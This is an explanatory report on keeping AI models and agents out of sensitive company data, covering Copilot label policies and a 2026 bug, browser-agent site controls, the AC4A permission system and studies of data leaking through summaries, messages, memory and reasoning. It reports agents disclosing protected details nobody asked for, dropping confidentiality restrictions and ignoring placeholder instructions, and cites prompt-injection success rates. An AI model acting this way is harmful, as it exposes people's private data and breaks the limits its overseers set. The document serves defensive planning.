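Microsoft has since closed this gap for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The Office application, which already reads the label to display it, now also passes it to the component that applies the policy. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) explains that the check therefore works for files on local drives, network drives and other companies' cloud storage. Existing policies cover the new locations automatically.

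Microsoft announced the extension in February and expected to complete it by late April, but a June update to its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) moved the expected date to the end of June. On 17 July Microsoft (2026) changed the status on its product roadmap from "Rolling out" to "Launched". Guidance describing the policy as limited to SharePoint and OneDrive is now out of date for these three applications.

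The extension does not cover uploads. The policy blocks Copilot when the office manager opens a labelled spreadsheet from her laptop in Excel, but does not scan the same spreadsheet if she uploads it to Copilot Chat. Microsoft's announcement mentions only Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, while many payslips are PDFs.

### The failure of January and February 2026

For several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled Confidential even where customers had a policy against it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. On 3 February, Microsoft published a service advisory, CW1226324, in which it blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

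The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* uses Microsoft's alerts to customers to reconstruct what happened next. Microsoft identified the faulty code and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem. But the fix was still rolling out on 10 February, and on 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring its deployment to the remaining systems. Some customers may therefore have gone about four weeks without the protection they had set up.

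The fault could have lasted longer, because 21 January may be when the first complaint was made rather than when the fault began. TechInformed notes that public copies of Microsoft's incident feed do not show when the defect entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

The fault was easy to miss. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave little hint that a security policy had failed. The Stack says the alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer covered it two weeks later. Even the writer at *Microsoft 365 for IT Pros*, whose organisation was on the affected list, learned of the problem from a reader's comment. By the time the writer ran the Project Bunny test, the fix had arrived and Copilot correctly refused.

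Sent Items is a bad folder to leave unprotected. If the office manager emails payslips to the accountant each month, the folder holds a copy of every one. It may also hold other people's messages, since TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads there, including incoming messages. *Microsoft 365 for IT Pros* points out that confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft should have been able to test that folder easily before release. It considers Drafts less important because nobody else has received those messages, but says Copilot should still have obeyed the policy there.

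### Did it matter if users saw only their own emails?

In a statement that The Stack printed in full, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said the affected emails were ones users had written themselves and kept in the two folders in Outlook's desktop version. It also said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

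The point about access is plausible, since people can normally read their own sent mail. It also matters, because a fault that let the junior designer search the office manager's mailbox would have been far worse.

But Microsoft could use the same defence for almost any failure of this policy, because the policy acts only on items that permissions already allow the user to open. If Microsoft had switched off every label rule for every customer, it could still have said that nobody saw anything they were not authorised to see. Customers set up the policy to control what the AI processes. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the user's clearance was irrelevant because the AI had no authorisation to process the emails.

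Excluding Copilot from confidential material is useful even when the user has full access to it. The company may have promised employees that no AI will process their medical notes, and a Copilot summary would break that promise no matter who reads it. The office manager might also ask Copilot for a project update and paste the answer into a message to all staff without noticing that one line came from a confidential email.

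Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". The settings may have been, but the label policy clearly failed to enforce a no-AI zone in two folders. The harm was probably small for most users, who saw summaries of emails they had written. However, Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had moved data out of organisations or whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within them.

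Customers could not have prevented the failure by configuring the policy more carefully. Harry Mylonas, an AWS governance architect, told The Stack that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Tony Redmond, who runs the *Microsoft 365 for IT Pros* series, was milder in the same article, saying that labels and policies were not bad tools just because a bug had stopped them from working. A label policy is worth having, but an organisation that would be in serious trouble if the policy failed needs a second barrier.

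### Adding a second barrier

Encryption is one option, because Copilot can't summarise text it can't decrypt. Microsoft says Copilot does not return emails protected with S/MIME, a standard for encrypting email, and is not available in Outlook while such an email is open. AI applications cannot open a password-protected document unless the user already has it open in the same application.

Whether Copilot can read an encrypted file depends on the type of encryption. Some organisations use a Microsoft service called Customer Key to supply their own keys for the data Microsoft stores. Copilot and Microsoft's ordinary search can still return this data, so an owner who knows only that the company's files are encrypted knows little about what Copilot can read.

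A label can also restrict Office applications directly. According to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026), one label setting now blocks every content-analysis feature in supported versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and the change applies automatically to existing labels that use the setting. This could stop Copilot from working on an open payroll spreadsheet even if the DLP policy failed. It would not have protected the emails in Sent Items, which Copilot Chat found by searching. Administrators can also use Restricted Content Discovery to hide an entire SharePoint site from Copilot's searches.

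### Documents without the right label

The policy doesn't protect payroll documents that nobody has labelled. Suppose the 20-person company has labelled 180 of its 200 payroll documents. Even if the policy works perfectly, Copilot withholds only those 180 and can still read the other 20.

Labelling 90% of the documents does not give 90% protection. When someone asks about pay, Copilot looks for documents that help answer the question. The policy excludes the labelled ones, so any payroll information in the answer comes from the 20 without labels. One of those 20 may also reveal much more than the rest. For example, a missing label on a company-wide salary spreadsheet would expose everyone's pay.

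The risk also builds up across similar documents. An employee has 12 monthly payslips, and any one of them usually reveals the salary. If each payslip has an independent one-in-ten chance of lacking a label, the assistant can read at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Labelling 99% of payslips would reduce that to about 11%.

Real gaps in labeling are unlikely to be independent. Someone might forget to label a whole folder, or the payroll software might export a year of reports without labels. Copilot might then be able to read every payslip for some employees and none for others, even though the overall percentage would look the same.

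The 90% is an assumption, and an organisation needs to measure its own rate. Hoitingh's November article describes a coverage report for each labelling policy and suggests treating coverage as a measure of data quality, with target dates. Coverage does not show whether the labels are correct. A payslip labelled Internal counts as labelled, but Copilot can read it if the policy excludes only Confidential files. To find errors like this, somebody who knows the payroll has to open a sample of files and check their labels.

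Bertram explains that no rule can exclude files that have no label, so the policy works as a blocklist. The company could approximate an allowlist by giving every file a default label, such as "Unreviewed", and excluding that label as well. Copilot could then read a document only after somebody had reviewed and relabelled it. This would be safer, but Copilot could read very few files at first.

The company could choose a narrower default that is easier to work with, setting the payroll library to label every file in it Confidential and leaving other documents alone. Hoitingh's December article recommends default labels for document libraries, including for files already stored there, as a practical way to cover older collections that AI tools can still reach. This setting would protect the payroll documents in the library, but not an unlabelled copy that the office manager saved in the all-staff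 folder two years ago.

Software can also apply labels automatically when it recognises sensitive content. Microsoft is raising the limits to 500,000 files a day for each organisation, with trial runs of up to 20 million files, according to Hoitingh. Labelling 20 million files at that rate would take 40 days. The 20-person company's problem is accuracy rather than speed. A card number has a recognisable format, but a salary could equally be an invoice total, and a note about an employee's illness may contain no number at all. Automatic labelling will probably find the obvious files and miss some that a person would recognise immediately.

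Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to add a control that will keep sensitive files and emails out of Microsoft Cowork's answers even if they have no label. Microsoft estimates that both the preview and the general release will come in January 2027. Hoitingh advises treating such dates as planning signals, not commitments, which seems wise given the delays to the storage extension and the external email control.

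The new control will apply only to content that Microsoft's software has classified as sensitive. It should cover an unlabelled spreadsheet full of bank account numbers if the software has detected them. Cowork will still be able to use an old salary list that the software hasn't classified as sensitive.

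## Can an agent that works through a browser or screen be kept out of an application?

An organisation can usually block an agent from a whole website or application. If the agent needs a page for its work, keeping it from reading one part of that page is much harder, because somebody first has to mark that part as off limits.

The barriers described so far mostly check a file's path or label before its contents reach the model, but a payroll service that runs in a browser has no path or label to check. Suppose the 20-person company uses such a service, and the office manager asks a browser agent whether the June pay run has gone through. The answer is one line at the top of the page, but the agent also reads the table of everyone's salary below it.

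### Screenshots as a leak

Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's browser extension, which reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms for the user. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, it takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. Software can refuse a request for a file because the request names the file, but a request for a screenshot doesn't identify what the image will contain.

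Opening the extension's side panel triggers a screenshot of the active tab. If the office manager opens the panel to ask about something else while the salary table is on her screen, the salaries enter the agent's context before she types anything. The screenshot may also remain after the task ends. The newer version of the panel saves sessions to the user's history, and she can reopen them on her other devices. When Claude approves its own actions, the automated safety check can use the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check.

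The extension uses the logins already in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, recommends it for systems that have no direct connection to Claude, such as internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals. A small company's payroll service could easily be one of them.

Anthropic suggests using a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. An agent that opens the payroll service there gets only the login page. This works like giving the agent restricted credentials, and it is probably the most dependable measure for a small company because nobody has to predict what a page will show. The owner should also leave off the optional link to the password manager 1Password, or at least keep the payroll login out of it, because 1Password can sign Claude in without revealing the password.

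### Site lists in Claude in Chrome

On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set an allowlist of sites that the Claude in Chrome extension may use and a blocklist of sites that it may never use, even if an employee gives permission. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* dates these lists to December 2025, almost four months after the first users got the extension. The extension is on by default for both plans, unless an Enterprise customer has already disabled it, so a company that has never opened the settings may have employees using it without either list.

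The same lists apply to the browser built into Anthropic's desktop application, where they come very close to creating a no-AI zone. If the office manager types the address of a blocked site into that browser, the page still loads for her, with a banner about the organisation's policy, but Anthropic says Claude's tools are disabled on it.

Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and adding sites over time. This approach would also keep Claude off sites the owner has not thought of, such as a pension provider's portal.

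Neither list covers every way to reach the same data. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude uses a connector before it tries the browser. If the company has connected its document store to Cowork, blocking the store's website doesn't disconnect it, so the owner has to remove the connector as well.

Claude in Chrome has stricter defaults for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. It is off until an owner turns it on, and even then it can't open any site until an owner allows particular sites or changes the default policy for all of them.

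The default doesn't make the extension suitable for patient records. Anthropic says its business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires with a supplier handling health data, does not cover Claude in Chrome, even after an owner turns it on. Anthropic also advises against using the extension on any page with regulated data. An owner could allow the clinic's records system with two clicks and have no contractual protection for what the screenshots capture. When Google (2025) brought Gemini in Chrome, its own browser assistant, to business customers in October 2025, it went further and blocked the assistant for every customer who had signed its HIPAA agreement.

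### Financial sites, from blocked to allowed on request

When Anthropic began testing the Claude for Chrome extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it blocked Claude from financial services sites, adult content and pirated content (Anthropic, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*; eWeek, *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, 2025).

The current safety article lists only adult and pirated content as blocked. Claude now asks for permission first on financial sites. The release notes up to December 2025 do not mention the change, so it probably came later.

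Anthropic replaced an exclusion with an approval step. At launch, an employee could not use Claude on the company's bank's website. Now she can, unless the owner has blocked the site. Her approval may also cover later actions, since Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a prompt where the user can allow a single action or choose "Always allow actions on this site".

Anthropic's guide prohibits Claude from making purchases, moving money or executing trades, whatever permission the user gives. So Claude should be able to read the company's balance and list of payees but not pay anyone. It is less clear how firmly this prohibition holds. Anthropic's article on desktop use says that similar prohibitions come from training and instructions and "aren't absolute", and that nobody should rely on them instead of blocking a sensitive application. Some banks also block outside agents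 from customer accounts.

Better defences against prompt injection may explain the change, though Anthropic gives no reason for it in its help pages. In the 2025 pilot, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In the tests published in August 2026, which used stronger attacks, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with all the safeguards on, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These results suggest that a malicious page is less likely to get Claude to misuse the user's bank account. Defences against prompt injection don't keep the salary table out of Claude's context, because it gets there without an attack.

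Anthropic's help pages are still inconsistent about the rule. *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* lists banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the default blocked categories that may make a site unavailable. An owner who read only that page would conclude that a bank's site was already blocked. The safety article prohibits typing in sensitive data, but the permissions guide allows it with the user's explicit consent.

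The safety article is probably right about financial sites, since the troubleshooting page repeats the 2025 categories. Either way, adding the bank to the company's own blocklist keeps Claude out, even if Anthropic changes the default again.

### How OpenAI's controls compare

By contrast, OpenAI said that the agent in its Atlas browser could work on financial sites from its launch in October 2025, but would pause there to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run the agent logged out of their accounts, which works the same way as Anthropic's separate profile.

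OpenAI's Atlas browser gave companies very little control over which sites it could open. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* listed blocklists and allowlists among the features it lacked, and told customers not to use it with regulated or confidential data. OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its browser agent into ChatGPT and Codex, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

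The replacement has more detailed rules than Claude in Chrome. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* says that all sites default to either Allow or Block, and an administrator can add exceptions. If an Allow rule and a Block rule match the same site, Block applies. Employees cannot override an administrator's restriction by giving approval. Uploads and downloads have their own settings, so the 20-person company could let the agent read the accountant's portal but not upload anything there.

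A site rule applies to an origin, which is the combination of protocol, host and port, and not to a single page. If the payroll table and the holiday calendar are on the same HR site and share an origin, an administrator can only allow the agent to access both or block it from both. The problem is larger with online document services, where the salary spreadsheet and the lunch rota usually have the same origin.

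The order of policies also matters. A company can have a general policy for everyone and separate ones for particular groups, and OpenAI's software reads them from top to bottom. If a group's policy has the setting "Stops after match", the software skips every policy below it, including the general one. If an administrator turns on that setting in a policy for the finance team and forgets to repeat the general policy's block on the bank's site, the block could stop applying to the people who have the bank login.

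### Agents that operate the whole desktop

Some agents can also work outside the browser, clicking and typing in any application on the computer. This feature, called computer use, has no sandbox between the agent and the applications. Anthropic offers it only on individual plans, not Team or Enterprise. OpenAI gives enterprise administrators app rules that work like its site rules. On Windows, a rule for an ordinary program checks the publisher's verified signature, so renaming a payroll program does not bypass the rule.

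Claude asks before it uses each application for the first time, and a user can put applications on a blocklist. In the command-line version for Macs, it also hides other visible applications while it works and leaves the user's terminal window out of its screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Hiding windows is a sensible way to prevent one kind of screenshot leak. If an office manager has the payroll program open beside the spreadsheet that Claude is editing, the payroll window disappears before Claude takes a screenshot, but Claude can still see any salaries in the spreadsheet itself.

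One application can also open another. Anthropic warns that when Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. If the payroll service emails a link that approves the pay run in one click, Claude could approve the pay run without seeing the page.

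The documentation is also inconsistent about investment and trading applications. The Cowork article says that Claude blocks them by default, but the command-line guide lists trading platforms as "view-only", which still lets an agent read everything in a brokerage account.

### Hiding part of a page with AC4A

Site and application rules can't solve the original problem, where one page contained both the pay-run status and the salaries. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system whose permissions work within a page. It applies the same set of permissions whether the agent calls an application's programming interface (API) or operates its web page. Sharma and Grossman built the system at the University of Washington and released the code.

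A permission in AC4A pairs a resource with an action. The resource is a path through a hierarchy that the application defines, much like a path to a folder. Permission to read the calendar for June 2026 looks like this:

Year(2026)::Month(June), read

A permission higher up the path covers everything beneath it, so permission to read Year(2026) includes every month of that year. A question mark stands for any value, so Year(?)::Month(January) means January in all years. The actions are usually read, write and create, and permission for one never allows another.

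When the agent attempts something, AC4A works out what the attempt needs and subtracts what the user has granted:

Remaining = Need − (Grant 1 ∪ Grant 2 ∪ …)

AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the agent needs, and allows the attempt only if nothing remains. If the agent needs to read the calendar for June and July but the user has granted only June, AC4A refuses the whole request and shows the user that permission for July is missing. Each application supplies its own function for the subtraction. A conservative function may treat a covered item as missing, which causes needless refusals but no leaks.

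For an API, the application also supplies a function that translates each call into the permissions it needs. A web page has no calls to translate, so AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of the page to resources and actions. The file identifies each part with a selector, the kind of pattern web designers use to style particular elements. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places a solid dark box marked with an X over every part the agent has no permission for. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

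On the payroll page, someone could link the salary table to a resource called Salaries and leave the status line unlinked. The office manager would see the whole page, while the agent would see the status line above a dark box where the table is.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A in two case studies, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In the first, the agent could play tic-tac-toe but needed permission to view or delete the history of earlier games. With read permission, it could see the history, but the delete buttons stayed covered. The second involved booking a flight using Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June, the agent could see June's appointments but not July's, and the button for saving new events stayed covered. On Expedia, permission for flights let the agent see the flight search, while pop-ups for car rental remained hidden.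 The agent could not book a flight until the user allowed that specific booking, and it then needed another permission to read the credit card.

AC4A made the right decision in every scenario the paper describes, but its developers chose the scenarios and deliberately triggered the requests it should refuse. They did not test it against an attacker, report a success rate over many tasks or measure how much ordinary work the boxes prevented. The case studies show that the design can work on real websites when it is configured correctly, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work in an office.

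AC4A's weak point is its configuration file. On a web page, anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, so AC4A acts as a blocklist there. With an API, the developer can instead make any unlisted call require broad permission. Outsiders can write a file for a page they don't control, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook without Microsoft's help. However, if the payroll supplier redesigns its page and the selector no longer matches the salary table, the dark box disappears and the agent sees the salaries. Sharma and Grossman call the need to maintain these files AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

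The boxes also cover only what appears on the screen. Many browser agents read a page's underlying text as well as pictures of it, so they can still read a table that has a box drawn over it. To prevent this, the system would probably have to delete the covered parts from the copy of the page that the agent receives.

AC4A also has a mode in which a language model writes and activates any missing permission by itself. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log, and a company that wanted a no-AI zone would have to turn it off.

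### Applications that exclude the agent themselves

An application's developer knows which parts are sensitive and doesn't have to keep up with redesigns made by someone else. Some developers already use operating-system settings to hide their windows from other software. They adopted these settings to guard against spyware and automatic screenshots, but several of the settings should also work against AI agents.

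In May 2025, the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows application in response to Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. The application now puts a digital rights management flag on its window, the same kind that stops people from taking screenshots of films, so the window appears blank in any screenshot. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), the flag works against Recall and "any other screenshot application", which should include an agent that relies on ordinary screenshots.

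The flag applies equally to Recall and to software that a person depends on. Signal warns that screen readers, which read the screen aloud for blind people, and magnifiers may not work properly with it. Signal still turned the setting on by default for everyone on Windows 11. Users can switch it off after confirming a warning, but a blind user who does so is exposed to Recall again. jlund blames Microsoft for not giving developers a more selective control, and points out that Recall already leaves out private browsing windows by default. The setting also protects only the computer it is on, so the other person in a conversation can still capture it.

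Android developers can use two separate settings to limit what other programs see. FLAG_SECURE keeps a window out of screenshots, and accessibilityDataSensitive hides part of a screen from accessibility services, the programs that read and operate other apps on behalf of disabled users. Malware uses the same access to steal passwords and press buttons, and an AI agent can use it to operate a phone.

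Esper, which makes software for managing Android devices, tested the difference with a mock authenticator app that displayed a one-time login code in three ways. An accessibility service read the code from the unprotected view and the one with FLAG_SECURE. Only the accessibility setting, which then had a different name, hid it. Developers who want to keep agents out of an app therefore need both settings, because an agent may take screenshots or read the screen through the accessibility service.

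The accessibility setting causes fewer problems for disabled users than Signal's flag does. It blocks only services not declared as accessibility tools, so a genuine screen reader can still read the hidden part aloud. An older technique that Guardsquare describes hides text from all accessibility services, so it is suitable only for parts of an app that people with accessibility needs never have to use.

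| Setting | What it blocks | Effect on people who use screen readers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's screen security on Windows | Any screenshot of the window | Screen readers and magnifiers may fail until the user turns it off |
| Android's FLAG_SECURE | Screenshots of the window | Accessibility services can still read the text |
| Android's accessibilityDataSensitive | Reading and operating the marked part through undeclared accessibility services | Declared screen readers still work |
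| Android's older accessibility delegates | Reading the text through any accessibility service | Screen readers cannot read it |

In December 2025, Google promoted accessibilityDataSensitive to developers as a defence in Android 16, although Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property* dates the setting to Android 14. Google recommends it for login pages, payment screens and anything that shows personal or financial data. Developers can add it with one line of code.

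The exemption for screen readers depends on developers describing their services honestly. Esper noted that malware could falsely declare itself an accessibility tool, although it would need some convincing accessibility features to get into Google's app store. Google says that the store rejects false declarations and that its security software blocks such apps on users' phones.

A developer might also honestly declare an AI agent as an accessibility tool because it helps blind people use their phones. Android would then let the agent read a payslip that the payroll app had hidden from every other agent. Blocking the agent would stop a blind employee who relies on it from reading the payslip, and the payroll app can't use the setting to admit a conventional screen reader but refuse one that sends the text to an AI model.

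## How does excluded information return through summaries, agent messages and memory?

Information leaves a no-AI zone when a person or an agent writes it somewhere else. An email that repeats one number from a protected file has a different path, and it has no label unless a person or a program adds one, so path-based deny rules and label-based DLP policies can both miss it. A rule on the source does not automatically cover data derived from it, such as a summary or a saved note.

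### Following one salary out of the payroll folder

Suppose the 20-person company has a no-AI zone that works. A deny rule keeps the office agent out of the payroll folder, and a label rule keeps it from using anything labelled Confidential. One spreadsheet in the folder lists the senior designer's salary as $61,000.

The design manager needs that figure for a budget. The office manager looks it up and emails back, "She's on $61,000, please be discreet." At the budget meeting, the design manager reads the number aloud, and the agent, which is taking notes, includes it in the summary. The agent also saves a line about the design budget, including the salary, to the memory it keeps between conversations. A month later, the junior designer asks the agent whether the team can afford a freelancer, and its answer mentions the senior designer's salary.

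| Where the salary is | Who put it there | Does the folder rule apply? | Does the label rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll spreadsheet | The office manager | Yes | Yes |
| Email to the design manager | The office manager | No | Only if she labels the email Confidential |
| Meeting summary | The agent, from what people said | No | Only if the summary gets its own label |
| Agent's memory | The agent, from the summary | No | Probably not, since the note is neither a file nor an email |
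| Answer to the junior designer | The agent, from its memory | No | No |

The agent never opened the payroll folder, and both rules worked as designed.

People made the first copies when the office manager typed the figure and the design manager said it aloud. Both had a right to know it, so no rule on agents could have stopped them. The company can ask staff to send links instead of retyping numbers, because the deny rule blocks any agent that follows the link. But a link is suitable only if the recipient is allowed to see the whole file, and the design manager probably shouldn't see everyone's pay.

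The company has more control over the later copies, which the agent made. It can decide which meetings the agent attends, what the agent saves and who can retrieve it. The company needs the same control over any agent it deliberately lets into the zone, for instance to check the monthly pay run, because that agent may pass what it reads to agents the company has kept out.

### Summaries keep the fact and lose the restriction

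The office manager asked for discretion about the salary, but that restriction was gone by the time the agent saved its note. Summarising seems to commonly have this effect. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. Each conversation contained facts the second agent needed, some sensitive details, and restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well each item survived, from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact).

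With a 25-word limit, the average score for restrictions fell from 0.95 to 0.69 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.88 to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Scores for the needed facts stayed at 0.97 or above. Across three models, between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely, while none of the needed facts did. A 25-word limit is severe, and the losses were smaller at 40 words, but a line in an agent's memory may well be only 25 words long.

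GPT-5-mini, as the second agent, disclosed the sensitive detail in 2 of 48 cases when it came with an explicit restriction, and in all 48 when it came without one. The wording also made a difference in a separate test, where GPT-5-mini leaked the detail in 35 of 48 cases when given a vague instruction to "use discretion" and in 2 when told plainly that the detail was confidential. The office manager's "please be discreet" is much closer to the vague instruction.

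The scenarios were synthetic and the models were not the strongest available, but a flagship model the researchers also tested lost restrictions at least as badly under the 25-word limit. When they applied the same measurement to 493 test cases written by other researchers, the average score for restrictions fell to 0.28.

### AgentLeak

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, explains why checking an agent's final answer is no longer enough. When a model only answered questions, a filter could inspect each answer before the user received it. An agent also writes queries, messages and memory entries, and any of these can contain sensitive data even if the final answer does not.

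*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and business. The agents in each scenario received a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers or salaries. Two experts in the relevant domain decided which fields the task required. A typical vault held 29 fields, and a typical task needed three.

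The researchers counted a leak whenever a field outside the permitted set appeared in a place they monitored. If V is the vault and A is the permitted set, a leak occurs when, for some field v that is in V but not in A:

similarity(v, text in the channel) > 0.72

A channel is anywhere text goes, such as the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory. The similarity test lets the definition cover paraphrases. If an agent writes that a patient "is being treated for diabetes", it has leaked the diagnosis without quoting the medical code.

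The detector first searched for canaries, which are unique fake values whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. It then searched for known formats such as social security numbers. Finally, a language model judged whether the remaining text disclosed a protected field in different words. On 1,000 test passages, the first two stages found 18% of the leaks, and all three together found 93%. An expert who checked 100 of the detected leaks agreed that 94 were leaks.

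El Yagoubi and colleagues ran every scenario on five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They dropped 21 runs that had timed out or recorded incomplete data, leaving 4,979. Each run included one attempt by a single agent and another by two agents, a coordinator and a worker.

| Place | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
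| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output, perhaps because the coordinator gave the worker a more structured task. But the coordinator tended to pass on the task's full background, including fields the worker didn't need. All five models leaked more in messages between the agents than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest leak rates, 3.3% in outputs and 28.1% in messages, and Mistral Large had the highest, 47.5% and 96.2%.

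In 41.7% of all runs, the final output was clean but a message or the memory contained a leak. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, an audit of outputs would have missed about three in five of the runs that leaked. The paper understates the problem by describing the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss.

### What the defences cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues also compared common defences on a smaller set of scenarios with no attacker.

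| Defence | Leaks in final output | Leaks in messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter that cleans the output | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard (Meta's safety filter) | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard (Meta's detector of prompt injection) | 8% | 29% |

The output filter almost eliminated leaks in the answer but did not reduce leaks in messages or memory, because it never received them. The researchers therefore built another filter that removed every field outside the permitted set before an agent sent a message or saved a note to memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in tasks where the agents had a legitimate need to share data. When the researchers blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents in another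 test, completion dropped to between 35% and 65%.

A loss of under five percentage points seems worthwhile for payroll. But the filter had a great advantage because the benchmark supplied a list of permitted fields for every task. A company would have to write those lists itself.

### How much weight AgentLeak can bear

All five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The study used English scenarios and only two agents. The rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. In separate tests of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 68.8% in the main experiment. The paper attributes this gap to attacks, but messages leaked in 69.3% of the main experiment's runs without an attack. The finding that messages leak more than outputs is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

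AgentLeak also defines a leak broadly. If a coordinator sends a patient's full record to a scheduling agent that needs only a name and a time, that counts as a leak even if no person ever reads the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that such unnecessary sharing differs from a breach in which an outsider obtains the data. For ordinary privacy purposes, many of these leaks may be harmless.

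A no-AI zone is different because its purpose is to control what agents read, so AgentLeak's definition fits it well. If the company lets a payroll agent into the zone but keeps the scheduling agent out, a message containing a salary breaches the zone as soon as the scheduling agent receives it.

### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models still leak protected information when a task encourages it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Google Docs, Slack and Salesforce. It counted a leak only when protected information reached an outside recipient who should not have had it, a narrower definition than AgentLeak's.

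In one example, an HR employee asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. While gathering material, the agent found the candidate's background check and included sensitive details from it in the update, which nobody had asked it to do.

Leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Every combination of model and agent software completed more than 93% of its tasks, so an agent can do office work very well and still leak information it should leave out. The software also affected the leak rate, with Claude Opus 5 leaking in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework. Over five runs of each task, the share of tasks that leaked at least once was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run.

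These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The results do show that the best models of late 2026 can't be relied on to withhold sensitive information once it is in their context. The average leak rate was 17.1% for card numbers and 84.7% for personal preferences, so information that does not look sensitive may be at greater risk.

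### Private data in reasoning text

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Users often don't see this text, but the agent's software may store it in logs. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied this reasoning by giving models invented personal profiles and asking whether to share particular details in situations such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details.

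The models mostly ignored this. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Real private data appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model. In most of the cases the researchers examined by hand, the model had repeated the detail it was considering. For example, a model asked whether to reveal a person's age would begin by writing the age down.

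A model's reasoning can also appear in its answer, which happened in 5.55% of outputs on average. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a user's age, then kept reasoning in the visible answer and stated the age there. Longer reasoning made the final answers more cautious but put more private data into the reasoning itself.

Green and colleagues then tried replacing private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model answered. This improved the privacy of the answers by about 3 percentage points on average and reduced their usefulness by about 8. They tested only open models, mostly with single questions rather than full agent tasks.

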